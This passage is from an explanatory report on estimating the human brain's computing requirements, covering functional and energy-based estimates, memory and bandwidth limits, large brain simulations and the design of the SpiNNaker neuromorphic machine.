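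What Carlsmith calls the functional method scales up from a part of the brain to the whole. If a program needs F FLOP/s to do the job of a piece of tissue that makes up a share s of the brain, doing the whole brain's job should take about F / s. For example, a program that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to replace a thousandth of the brain implies 10¹³ FLOP/s for all of it. Researchers need to know what the tissue does, but not how it works. F is easy to measure, but they usually have to guess how much of the tissue's job the program does and whether the rest of the brain is similar.

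### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Hans Moravec, who built robots that could see, treated each ganglion cell as reporting whether its patch of the image contained an edge or a movement. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one of these. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calculated:

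10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up by volume gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec used MIPS (millions of instructions per second), so the figure often appears as 100 million MIPS. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

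This leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The estimate is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It still falls within the range obtained by counting spikes.

The estimate depends a good deal on the choice to scale by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later retrospective, Moravec recalled first scaling up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He came to prefer mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg preferred the neuron count, objecting that the retina and the brain are built too differently for their volumes to be comparable. The retina's weight is also uncertain. Moravec used 0.02 grams and Rahul Sarpeshkar 0.4, a twentyfold difference that changes the result by the same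 factor.

The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, respond when an expected flash fails to appear, adjust to different light levels and suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Ten images a second may also be too few, since people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, but it is unclear how much of the retina's work they cover.

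### Deep-network models of the retina

More recent models are deep neural networks trained to predict exactly when ganglion cells will fire. Such networks pass an input through several layers of simple units and learn their settings from examples. Carlsmith derived much higher estimates from two of these models.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network in 2019 to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, and the cells' own variability limits any model to about 0.8. Predicting one cell for one second took about 2×10¹⁰ FLOPs. Almost all of that computation happens in early layers that many cells can share, so the computation needed per cell depends on how many share them. It is about 2×10⁹ FLOP/s per cell with ten cells and about 10⁷ with 2,500. Carlsmith, who admits to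 having no clear way to choose between these figures, used the lower one, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. The higher one would have given 2×10¹⁵.

In 2017, Batty and colleagues used a two-layer recurrent network (one that feeds its previous state back into itself) to predict the firing of primate ganglion cells. It captured about 80% of the explainable variation. The network needs about 10⁵ FLOPs for every 0.83 milliseconds, or 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how far cells could share the network, so he counted a full network for each of the retina's roughly one million ganglion cells, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

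Scaling these figures up to the brain gives the following results.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4×10³ | 4×10¹² | 4×10¹⁶ to 4×10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4×10³ to 10⁵ | 4×10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4×10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |

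The deep networks therefore imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, and most of that range is above 10¹⁷. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the estimate based on counting spikes is too low, because the networks were early attempts and nobody had shown that they needed to be so large. Carlsmith also notes that the salamander network uses about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, while a good image classifier can label ten colour images of 224 by 224 pixels every second with half as much computation. The classifier must also do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges. This suggests that predicting every spike takes far more computation than seeing does.

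But even these networks don't reproduce a whole retina. Their makers trained them on a narrow set of images and left out adaptation to light. The rest of the brain may also be harder to imitate than the retina, which learns less and has fewer connections and feedback loops. Moravec argued instead that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina researchers were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, but nobody has shown whether this makes the estimate for the whole brain too high or too low.

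### Kurzweil's two figures, and Drexler's

Ray Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second comes from counting connections. In 2005, Kurzweil also made a functional estimate using Lloyd Watts's simulations of the human auditory system. Working out where a sound comes from took about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and Kurzweil estimated that this task uses 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

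The hundredfold gap between the two figures largely disappears if the estimate based on counting connections assumes a realistic firing rate. The higher figure nevertheless remains a convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, for example, uses it, and it falls in the middle of the range the paper gives for published estimates, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷.

The engineer Eric Drexler applied the same method to language in 2019. A speech recogniser that could match people at transcription needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If transcription occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, matching the whole brain takes no more than 10¹² FLOP/s. A translation system needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain if translation occupies 1% of it. Drexler made several such comparisons and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts'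 *Brain performance in FLOPS*. These estimates are low partly because they treat the software as doing the whole human task. A person who translates a sentence also understands it well enough to answer questions about it or notice that it is false, but translation programs of that period could do little of this.

### The visual cortex

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith based another functional estimate on EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that performs a related task. In a standard test with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses include the correct label for about 95% of images. One human tester achieved 94.9%.

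The calculation begins with figures that are fairly solid. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOPs to classify an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. The estimate for the brain is then

B = 10¹⁰ × k / s

where s is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into recognising images and k is the factor by which the classifier would have to grow to do it as well as a person.

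| | Share of visual cortex used | Share of whole brain (s) | Growth needed (k) | Brain estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3×10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

V1, the primary visual cortex, is where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. In the middle case, the classifier's computing power increases to 10¹² FLOP/s, and the classifier represents between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the brain.

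Both s and k are mostly guesses, and Carlsmith calls them "very made-up". For s, he put the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons at 1% to 10%, without a good source for the whole region, and then had to choose how much of that region is busy with recognition. The low end of the growth factor k has slightly more support. The eye sends signals from about a million ganglion cells, while the classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, which suggests a factor of about ten. Classifiers also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and their performance fell by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet, a test set of more realistic photographs. A model that did better used about 100 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith multiplied this by another ten for the remaining gap and says he pulled the resulting 1,000 "out of thin air".

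Recordings from monkeys provide a rough check on s. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in V1 and found that the image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In those neurons the average was about 28%, and a network trained to classify images could predict about half of that. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 7%. If this approximates the share of V1 that does the same kind of work as the classifier, the assumed 1% was too low, and the high estimate should come down by a factor of seven. It may be a poor measure of that share, because predicting a neuron's activity isn't the same as doing its job. V1 also does other things. In mice, for example, the neurons that represent images also reflect the animal's movements.

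There may be no right value of s. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The question has no clear meaning, so neither a millionth nor any smaller number would be a safe lower limit.

Using different software would also change the estimate. EfficientDet-D7, which locates every object in a picture, uses about 300 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2, but it also does more of what the visual cortex does, so it should count as a larger share of the brain. Classifiers also spend many of their operations multiplying by zero, which the event-driven count of spikes leaves out. The chip maker Cerebras says that 50% to 98% of the multiplications are wasted this way. Removing them could lower the estimate by a factor of 2 to 50.

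The three results together cover nearly the same range as the estimate from counting spikes, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because other guesses for s and k could easily have produced a different range. The calculation is more useful for working out what a higher estimate would require. To get well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, one has to assume that a classifier that nearly matches people on a standard test needs about a thousandth as much computing power as 1% of V1. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that 10¹⁷ is not far too low.

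### The ceiling set by energy

Physics offers a way to limit the estimate from above. When a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, nobody can work out from the answer which two numbers went in. The computer has erased information. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit must release at least

E = k T ln 2

of energy into the surroundings, where k is now Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. The principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 has only one possible state after the computer resets it, so the computer's entropy has gone down. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat.

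The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, and 20 watts is 20 joules per second:

E = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 / (3×10⁻²¹) ≈ 7×10²¹ bits erased per second

If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer with the brain's energy supply could perform at most 7×10²¹ FLOP/s. More realistically, an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits, which lowers the maximum to about 9×10²⁰ FLOP/s. The best digital multiplier circuit in one comparison erases 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower it further, to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

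This is not a strict bound on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because Landauer's principle limits erasures, not FLOPs. A machine might need many FLOPs to reproduce a process that erases very little. For instance, finding the two prime factors of a large number takes a lot of arithmetic but need not erase any information, because multiplying the factors gives the original number back. In theory, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps that erase almost nothing, using modestly more time and memory. If the brain worked like that, 20 watts could support far more useful computation than the ceiling implies.

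Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith consulted doubted that it does. Jess Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain may only need them to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or to the right. Paul Christiano replied that if useful reversible operations had been available to evolution, brains might have relied on them from the start.

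The brain's actual energy use is better evidence. A single spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT to move roughly one bit along an axon. Even one molecule of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, releases about 25 kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2×10²⁰ of them per second, so on that assumption 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Biology could in principle contain a much more energy-efficient process, and Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought this possible. But the brain is warm and noisy and moves its chemical signals by diffusion, none of which suits near-reversible computing. This argument depends on a judgement about how much computation a cell gets out of its fuel, and hardly uses Landauer's principle.

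Much of the 20 watts isn't used for computing. By loose estimates, 40% of the brain's energy goes to housekeeping, such as making proteins. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) separate the energy used for computing from the energy used for communication. If the cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, as Peter Lennie estimated, 0.2 watts is about 2% of the cortex's supply. Putting 0.2 watts into Landauer's formula gives about 7×10¹⁹ erasures per second, a hundredth of the ceiling for the whole brain. This lower ceiling covers only the cortex and depends on where one draws the line between computing a signal and sending it. It still relies on the assumption of at least one erasure per FLOP.

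The full ceiling is less than ten times the roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s that Carlsmith gets by replacing every neuron with Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network, so anyone who accepts that figure must believe that the brain computes close to a physical limit. A detailed emulation can exceed the ceiling without contradiction, because simulating a physical process may take far more operations than the process performs.

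### Carlsmith's judgement and later estimates

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at below 10%. In this judgement he gives the most weight to the count of spikes and less to the functional estimates. Another method, which infers computing power from the brain's data traffic, gives results up to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he did not vet them.

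Carlsmith also estimated the computing power needed for a more specific kind of model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. His median is again about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with about a 15% chance that less than 10¹³ would be enough. A program that doesn't copy the brain's structure might need less.

These are the degrees of belief of one person, Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy. He acknowledges that he did not try to interview a representative sample of neuroscientists. Who he spoke to depended on who was willing to discuss the subject, who earlier interviewees recommended and who had professional connections to his circle. He thinks these selection effects plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low figures. A neuroscientist who considers the question misguided is presumably less likely to agree to an interview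 about it.

Later writers have mostly adopted Carlsmith's figure or adjusted it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number but raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The result for the tasks that are hardest to automate is 10²⁴ FLOP per year, or about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of 100. The increase mainly reflects a guess that software will get less out of each operation than the brain does, rather than a different view of the brain itself. Ma and Guo give a higher estimate for the brain, roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, but they assume that every neuron fires at its maximum rate.

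### Five reference values

Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts. The table uses five values to show how the price of brain-equivalent hardware depends on the assumptions. The last column gives the number of V100 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, needed to reach each value.

| FLOP/s | What it represents | V100s at peak speed |
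|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low estimate: one FLOP per arriving spike, with the fewest synapses and the lowest firing rate | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | Central estimate: more likely than not enough, in Carlsmith's judgement | 10 |
| 10¹⁷ | High estimate: 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, or a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | Emulation as a spiking neural network (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10,000 |
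| 10²² | Emulation that includes ion channels and currents (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 100 million |

The values up to 10¹⁷ are for a machine that only has to do the work, so they are the ones to compare with a wage. The two emulation figures become relevant if engineers have to copy the brain's workings to get the work done.

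## Memory and data movement: what operations per second leave out

Carlsmith's figures apply to a computer whose arithmetic units always have data to work on. A program that models a brain usually leaves those units waiting for data, because it has to store a record for every synapse, find the right records whenever a neuron spikes, and send the spike to other chips. A machine with a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may therefore lack the memory to hold the model, or may run it far too slowly.

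### Storing the synapses

The record for a synapse must contain its weight, which takes one byte at the 8-bit precision that Carlsmith guesses is enough. The program also needs to know where the synapse leads. Naming one of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, though good indexing can shorten this. Many models add a transmission delay. Four bytes per synapse is a lean allowance, and it gives:

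10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 4 bytes = 400 to 4,000 terabytes

Nvidia's B300, a data-centre GPU released in 2025, has 288 gigabytes of memory and can perform more than 2×10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. That speed exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain, but storing the brain's synapses would take between 1,400 and 14,000 B300s. Neurons hardly affect the total, because even 100 bytes for each would add only 10 terabytes.

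The machine must also read these records fast enough. In an event-driven program, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second, and at four bytes per spike the program reads 40 to 4,000 terabytes per second. A B300 can read about 8 terabytes per second, so 5 to 500 of them could keep up if the data were stored in the order the program reads it. A time-based program, which updates every synapse every millisecond, would need 50,000 to 500,000 B300s. Memory capacity is therefore the tighter limit for event-driven programs, and memory bandwidth is the tighter limit for time-based ones.

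These figures, like the FLOP/s estimates, are not minimums. A program that did the same work without storing a number for every synapse could need much less.

### The memory wall

Chip designers have found it much easier to speed up arithmetic than data delivery. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. In their example, a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store nearby and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, memory alone sets the program's speed, and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

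*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the speeds have diverged in server hardware over 20 years. The last column below shows how long a hundredfold improvement takes at the paper's growth rates.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years | Years for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0× | 60,000× | 8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× | 20 |
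| Interconnect bandwidth (between chips) | 1.4× | 30× | 27 |

AI chips can still rarely sustain their peak speed and spend a growing share of their time waiting for data, according to *Co-Fabric* (2026), a paper on connecting such chips. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), an outlook for AI hardware, adds that delays, bandwidth and coordination between chips become the dominant constraints once a model is spread over many of them. A forecast that extrapolates the price of FLOP/s will therefore be too optimistic for any program that spends most of its time waiting for data.

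Whether a program waits for memory depends on its **arithmetic intensity**, the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it reads. A B300 can do more than 250 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. Delivering a spike takes perhaps one FLOP and requires reading a four-byte record. That is an intensity of 0.25, at which the chip would run at about a thousandth of its peak speed. At Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, it would reach only about a tenth of its peak.

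Language models can have the same problem. Gholami and colleagues compared GPT-2 with BERT-Base, an older model of about the same size that needs about as many FLOPs. GPT-2 took much longer to run because it generates text one piece at a time and has to read its weights again for each piece. An AI company can reduce this repeated reading by serving many users together and using each weight for all of them once it has been read. This would help less with simulated brains, because different neurons would be firing in each copy at any moment, and copies that learned would soon have different weights.

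Programmers can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. When training a network, they can discard some intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can cut memory use by up to a factor of five with about 20% more computation. The largest brain simulations do something similar with synapses.

### Counting the brain's messages

AI Impacts chose to compare brains with computers using traversed edges per second (TEPS), the measure behind the Graph 500 ranking of supercomputers, because it does not depend on how much arithmetic a spike is worth. The benchmark builds a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges. It then picks a starting point and measures how fast the computer can spread outwards along the edges to every point it can reach. This takes little arithmetic but a great many jumps between locations in memory.

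AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each neuron as a point and each synapse as an edge. A spike that passes through a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS

Sequoia, the fastest machine in the November 2014 ranking, reached 2.3×10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's estimated range. By this measure, it was between roughly as fast as the brain and about thirty times slower. At the prices of the time, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

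AI Impacts thought communication was the right thing to measure because the brain spends at least 10% of its energy on it, by their estimate, and because larger computers need disproportionately more connections between their processors. The comparison is still loose. It ignores communication inside neurons, and the exact timing of a spike might carry information that following an edge does not. The benchmark's networks also average about 32 links per point, while AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. But many of the brain's connections are local, which should make them easier for a computer to handle than random ones.

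AI Impacts converted TEPS to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in existing supercomputers. The range it adopted for the brain, 10¹⁶ to 3.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, implies a ratio of roughly 500 FLOP/s per TEPS. This range falls in the upper half of Carlsmith's, but it is weaker evidence for a high figure than it seems, because the TEPS estimate uses the same synapse count and firing rate as the spike count. Only the ratio is new, and it reflects how engineers built supercomputers around 2014. If later machines followed the trends that Gholami and colleagues found, the ratio would rise by a factor of 23 to 45 in ten years, depending on whether memory or interconnect is the bottleneck, and the same brain would appear to need that many times more FLOP/s. The converted figure is best read as the arithmetic speed of a supercomputer that can carry the brain's traffic, which may be more than the program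 needs.

Paul Christiano argued that the brain's communication resembles that of a single GPU. If that GPU is a V100, the comparison suggests about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least a hundred times less than the TEPS method gives.

Much of this disagreement comes from different ways of counting messages. If a computer sends one message per spike, with five bytes to identify the neuron, then 10¹¹ neurons firing at 0.1 to 1 spike per second produce 50 to 500 gigabytes of messages per second, which is within the memory bandwidth of one V100. The TEPS method counts the spike again at each of the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses it reaches, which makes the traffic thousands of times larger. In a brain, the axon's branches carry these copies and each synapse stores its weight where the spike arrives, whereas a GPU has to fetch the weights from memory. Christiano's comparison is therefore more informative about how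 much information the brain moves, and the TEPS count is more informative about the work of simulating a brain on conventional hardware.

### Brain-scale simulations

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains.

In 2013, a Japanese and German team ran a network of 1.73 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, using the simulation program NEST. The network had about 2% as many neurons as the human brain, and the machine needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity.

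In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. They based the wiring on brain scans of one of the researchers and ran the model on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. At the lower firing rate, simulating an eight-hour working day would take the whole cluster about three weeks.

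The cluster had more than enough arithmetic capacity for the simulation. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the project, gives its peak speed as 1.26×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 7 spikes per second, the model's 47.8 trillion synapses receive about 3.3×10¹⁴ spikes per simulated second. Even at 100 FLOPs per spike, the cluster could process them in about a quarter of a second at peak speed. Updating 86 billion simple neurons every millisecond would add only hundredths of a second. Simulating that second actually took 65 seconds, which Lu and colleagues attribute to memory access and to the volume of spikes that GPUs must exchange within milliseconds.

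Lower firing rates would not have shortened the running time much. Raising the rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second more than quadrupled the number of spikes but less than doubled the running time, so most of the time at 7 spikes per second probably went on work that does not depend on how many neurons fire.

The cluster's 224 terabytes of GPU memory come to less than five bytes per synapse. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), the Lu model does not store information about individual synapses. Golosio and colleagues used a GPU version of NEST that does store this information, and simulated 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs with 64 gigabytes each. That is about a twentieth as many synapses as Lu and colleagues simulated, on about a fourteenth as many GPUs, each with four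 times the memory.

Golosio and colleagues also ran a smaller model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex on 32 V100s. It had 4.1 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time, even though ten V100s have enough peak speed to match Carlsmith's central estimate for the entire human brain. Each GPU held only one cortical area because no more would fit.

The same group expects JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, to handle a network of 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about the scale of the human cortex. The paper's evidence for this is an extrapolation. To estimate the memory needed for larger networks, the researchers had a few processors build only their own share of the network, and simulated no activity. Futurism's *Computer Brain* nonetheless presented this projection as a demonstration that such a network could run on JUPITER.

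In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model needs at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes to fit in memory, and these have about 2.7 million gigabytes in total, or 27 bytes per synapse. The full run used 18,432 nodes and sustained 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, around 1% of their peak speed.

Much of the engineering in CerebroSim went into sending spikes. The average message is 357 bytes long, and network links are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages sent one at a time would use about 4% of the available bandwidth. Each process, one of 16 on every node, has to reach about 19,000 others on average. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way. They also take advantage of the time a spike needs to travel along an axon, which averages 76 steps in their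 model. A message can go out early and travel while the processors are busy with other work, as long as it arrives before the simulated spike does. The program ran 59% to 262% faster with this scheme than with standard communication routines. (The designers of SpiNNaker dealt with the problem in hardware, by building a network for very small packets.)

Another recent simulation used a similar amount of hardware for a far smaller brain. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has fewer than ten million neurons, but each is represented as a branching tree of compartments. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post about the project, reports that the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time.

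| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Golosio and colleagues, macaque vision | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 |
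| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

### Why size is not fidelity

A model with as many neurons as a brain can still be a poor copy of it. Both human-scale models use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and neither can learn. Lu and colleagues also leave out transmission delays and most types of receptor and ion channel. Their neurons have at most about 1,000 inputs on average, although they note that the real number can be as high as 10,000. Feng and colleagues include delays but draw both the delays and the synaptic weights from random distributions. They leave out learning because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

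The fixed random wiring also allows the simulation to use much less memory. CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires, using a random number generator that always starts from the same seed and so produces the same synapses. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and better indexing cut memory use to 22% of the original. Izhikevich used the same approach when his model would not fit in memory. It works only if the synapses never change and their particular values don't matter. A worker's skills presumably depend on weights that experience has set individually, and a program has to store those.

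The tests of these models are correspondingly modest. Lu and colleagues compared their simulation with functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. At rest, the simulated and measured signals had a correlation of 0.93, but the researchers had tuned the model to those signals. They then simulated a task in which the scanned researcher had rated how pleasant some pictures were. The model received input inferred from the researcher's own visual cortex, not the pictures themselves, and its activity had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real brain's. Over 30 trials, ratings predicted from that activity had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones.

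Network size contributed little to the match at rest. The team had fitted a version with 200 million neurons and about 100 synapses per neuron, and found that much larger networks with the same structure produced very similar signals. This is expected, because functional MRI averages over millions of neurons at each point. Markus Diesmann, one of Golosio's co-authors, maintains that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". He may be right, but functional MRI is too coarse to detect such differences, and none of these models does work that an employer would pay for.

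More biological detail could greatly increase the computation needed. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse simulation. If that speed and the 32-fold slowdown describe the same run, each neuron took about 2.6×10¹⁰ FLOPs per simulated second. At that rate, simulating 10¹¹ neurons in real time would take nearly 3×10²¹ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's estimate for replacing every neuron with Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network.

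Wang and Aimone (2024) comment on the Lu model in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. They think today's largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse in simplified form. At that level, communication through synapses uses far more computing resources than updating neurons. They suggest that learning and realistic dendrites could eventually reverse this, so arithmetic would again matter more. They also point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so researchers would want simulations that run much faster than real time.

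## SpiNNaker: design, measured performance and cost

Ordinary computers simulate large networks slowly mainly because they have to fetch data for so many synapses and deliver so many spikes. Engineers at the University of Manchester built SpiNNaker (Spiking Neural Network Architecture) specifically for those two jobs. It is neuromorphic hardware, meaning its architecture imitates a network of neurons. Its builders have published its speed, energy use and funding. Scaling those figures up gives a price for a brain-sized machine without requiring an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

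### The design

The project began with Steve Furber, one of the two original designers of the ARM processor. According to eeNews Europe's *SpiNNaker neuromorphic supercomputer reaches one million cores*, the full machine has 57,600 chips. Each chip has 18 small ARM cores (independent processors) and 128 megabytes of memory, for a total of 1,036,800 cores and more than 7 terabytes of memory. On each chip, one core manages the others, one is a spare, and 16 simulate neurons.

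The designers worked out the size of the machine from the brain. They wanted to model a billion neurons in real time, or about 1% of a human brain. Furber, Lester and colleagues, in *Overview of the SpiNNaker system architecture*, give the calculation:

10⁹ neurons × 1,000 synapses each = 10¹² synapses

10¹² synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10¹³ spike arrivals per second

10¹³ arrivals per second × 20 instructions = 2×10¹⁴ instructions per second

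2×10¹⁴ ÷ 2×10⁸ instructions per second for each core = 10⁶ cores

Each core therefore has to simulate about 1,000 neurons and a million synapses. Most of its computation is for synapses, so it can simulate only about 100 neurons if each has 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000.

For 86 billion neurons, the same calculation gives 1.7×10¹⁶ instructions per second, which is between Carlsmith's central and high estimates. The comparison is rough because an ARM instruction is not a FLOP, and Furber and colleagues assume a firing rate 10 to 100 times higher than Carlsmith does.

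SpiNNaker keeps each synapse in the memory of the chip where the spike arrives, much as a brain does, so only the identity of the neuron that fired has to travel between chips. This fits in a five-byte packet, with four bytes for the identity and one for control. The packet needs no time stamp because the network delivers it so quickly, by biological standards, that its arrival time is close enough to the time the neuron fired.

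The designers gave up some guarantees that other parallel computers provide. A core can always send a packet, but if the network is congested, the packet may take a detour or be lost. The machine also has to keep working with broken parts. Furber said in New Electronics' *Thinking machines* that about one per cent or less of it is out of action at any one time.

### The path of one spike

1. A core updates its neurons in turn at every time step, normally once a millisecond. When a neuron's voltage crosses the threshold, the core sends a packet with that neuron's identity to the router on its chip.
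2. The router looks for the identity in a table, which can have up to 1,024 entries according to *SpiNNTools* (2018), a paper on the machine's software. Each entry consists of a key, a mask and a route. The mask selects which bits of the identity have to match the key, so a single entry can cover a large group of neurons. The route lists the neighbouring chips and local cores that should receive a copy.
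3. The packet passes from chip to chip, taking about 0.2 microseconds for each. Every chip has links to six neighbours. Routers copy the packet only where its routes divide, so the copies spread out like the branches of an axon.
4. A core that receives the packet looks up where the chip's shared memory holds the synapses from that neuron. It copies this list into its own small, fast memory.
5. Each synapse on the list takes up 32 bits, including 16 for the weight, 8 for the target neuron and 4 for the delay. The core adds the weight to a running total for the target neuron. Every neuron has 16 such totals, one for each of the coming time steps, and the delay determines which one the core uses.
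6. When that time step arrives, the core adds the total to the neuron's input and updates its voltage. If the voltage crosses the threshold, the neuron fires and the process starts again.

SpiNNaker is therefore event-driven at its synapses, while its neurons update at every time step. A neuron with thousands of targets sends one packet, which the machine copies on the way to them. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the machine's successor.

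### Planned and actual size

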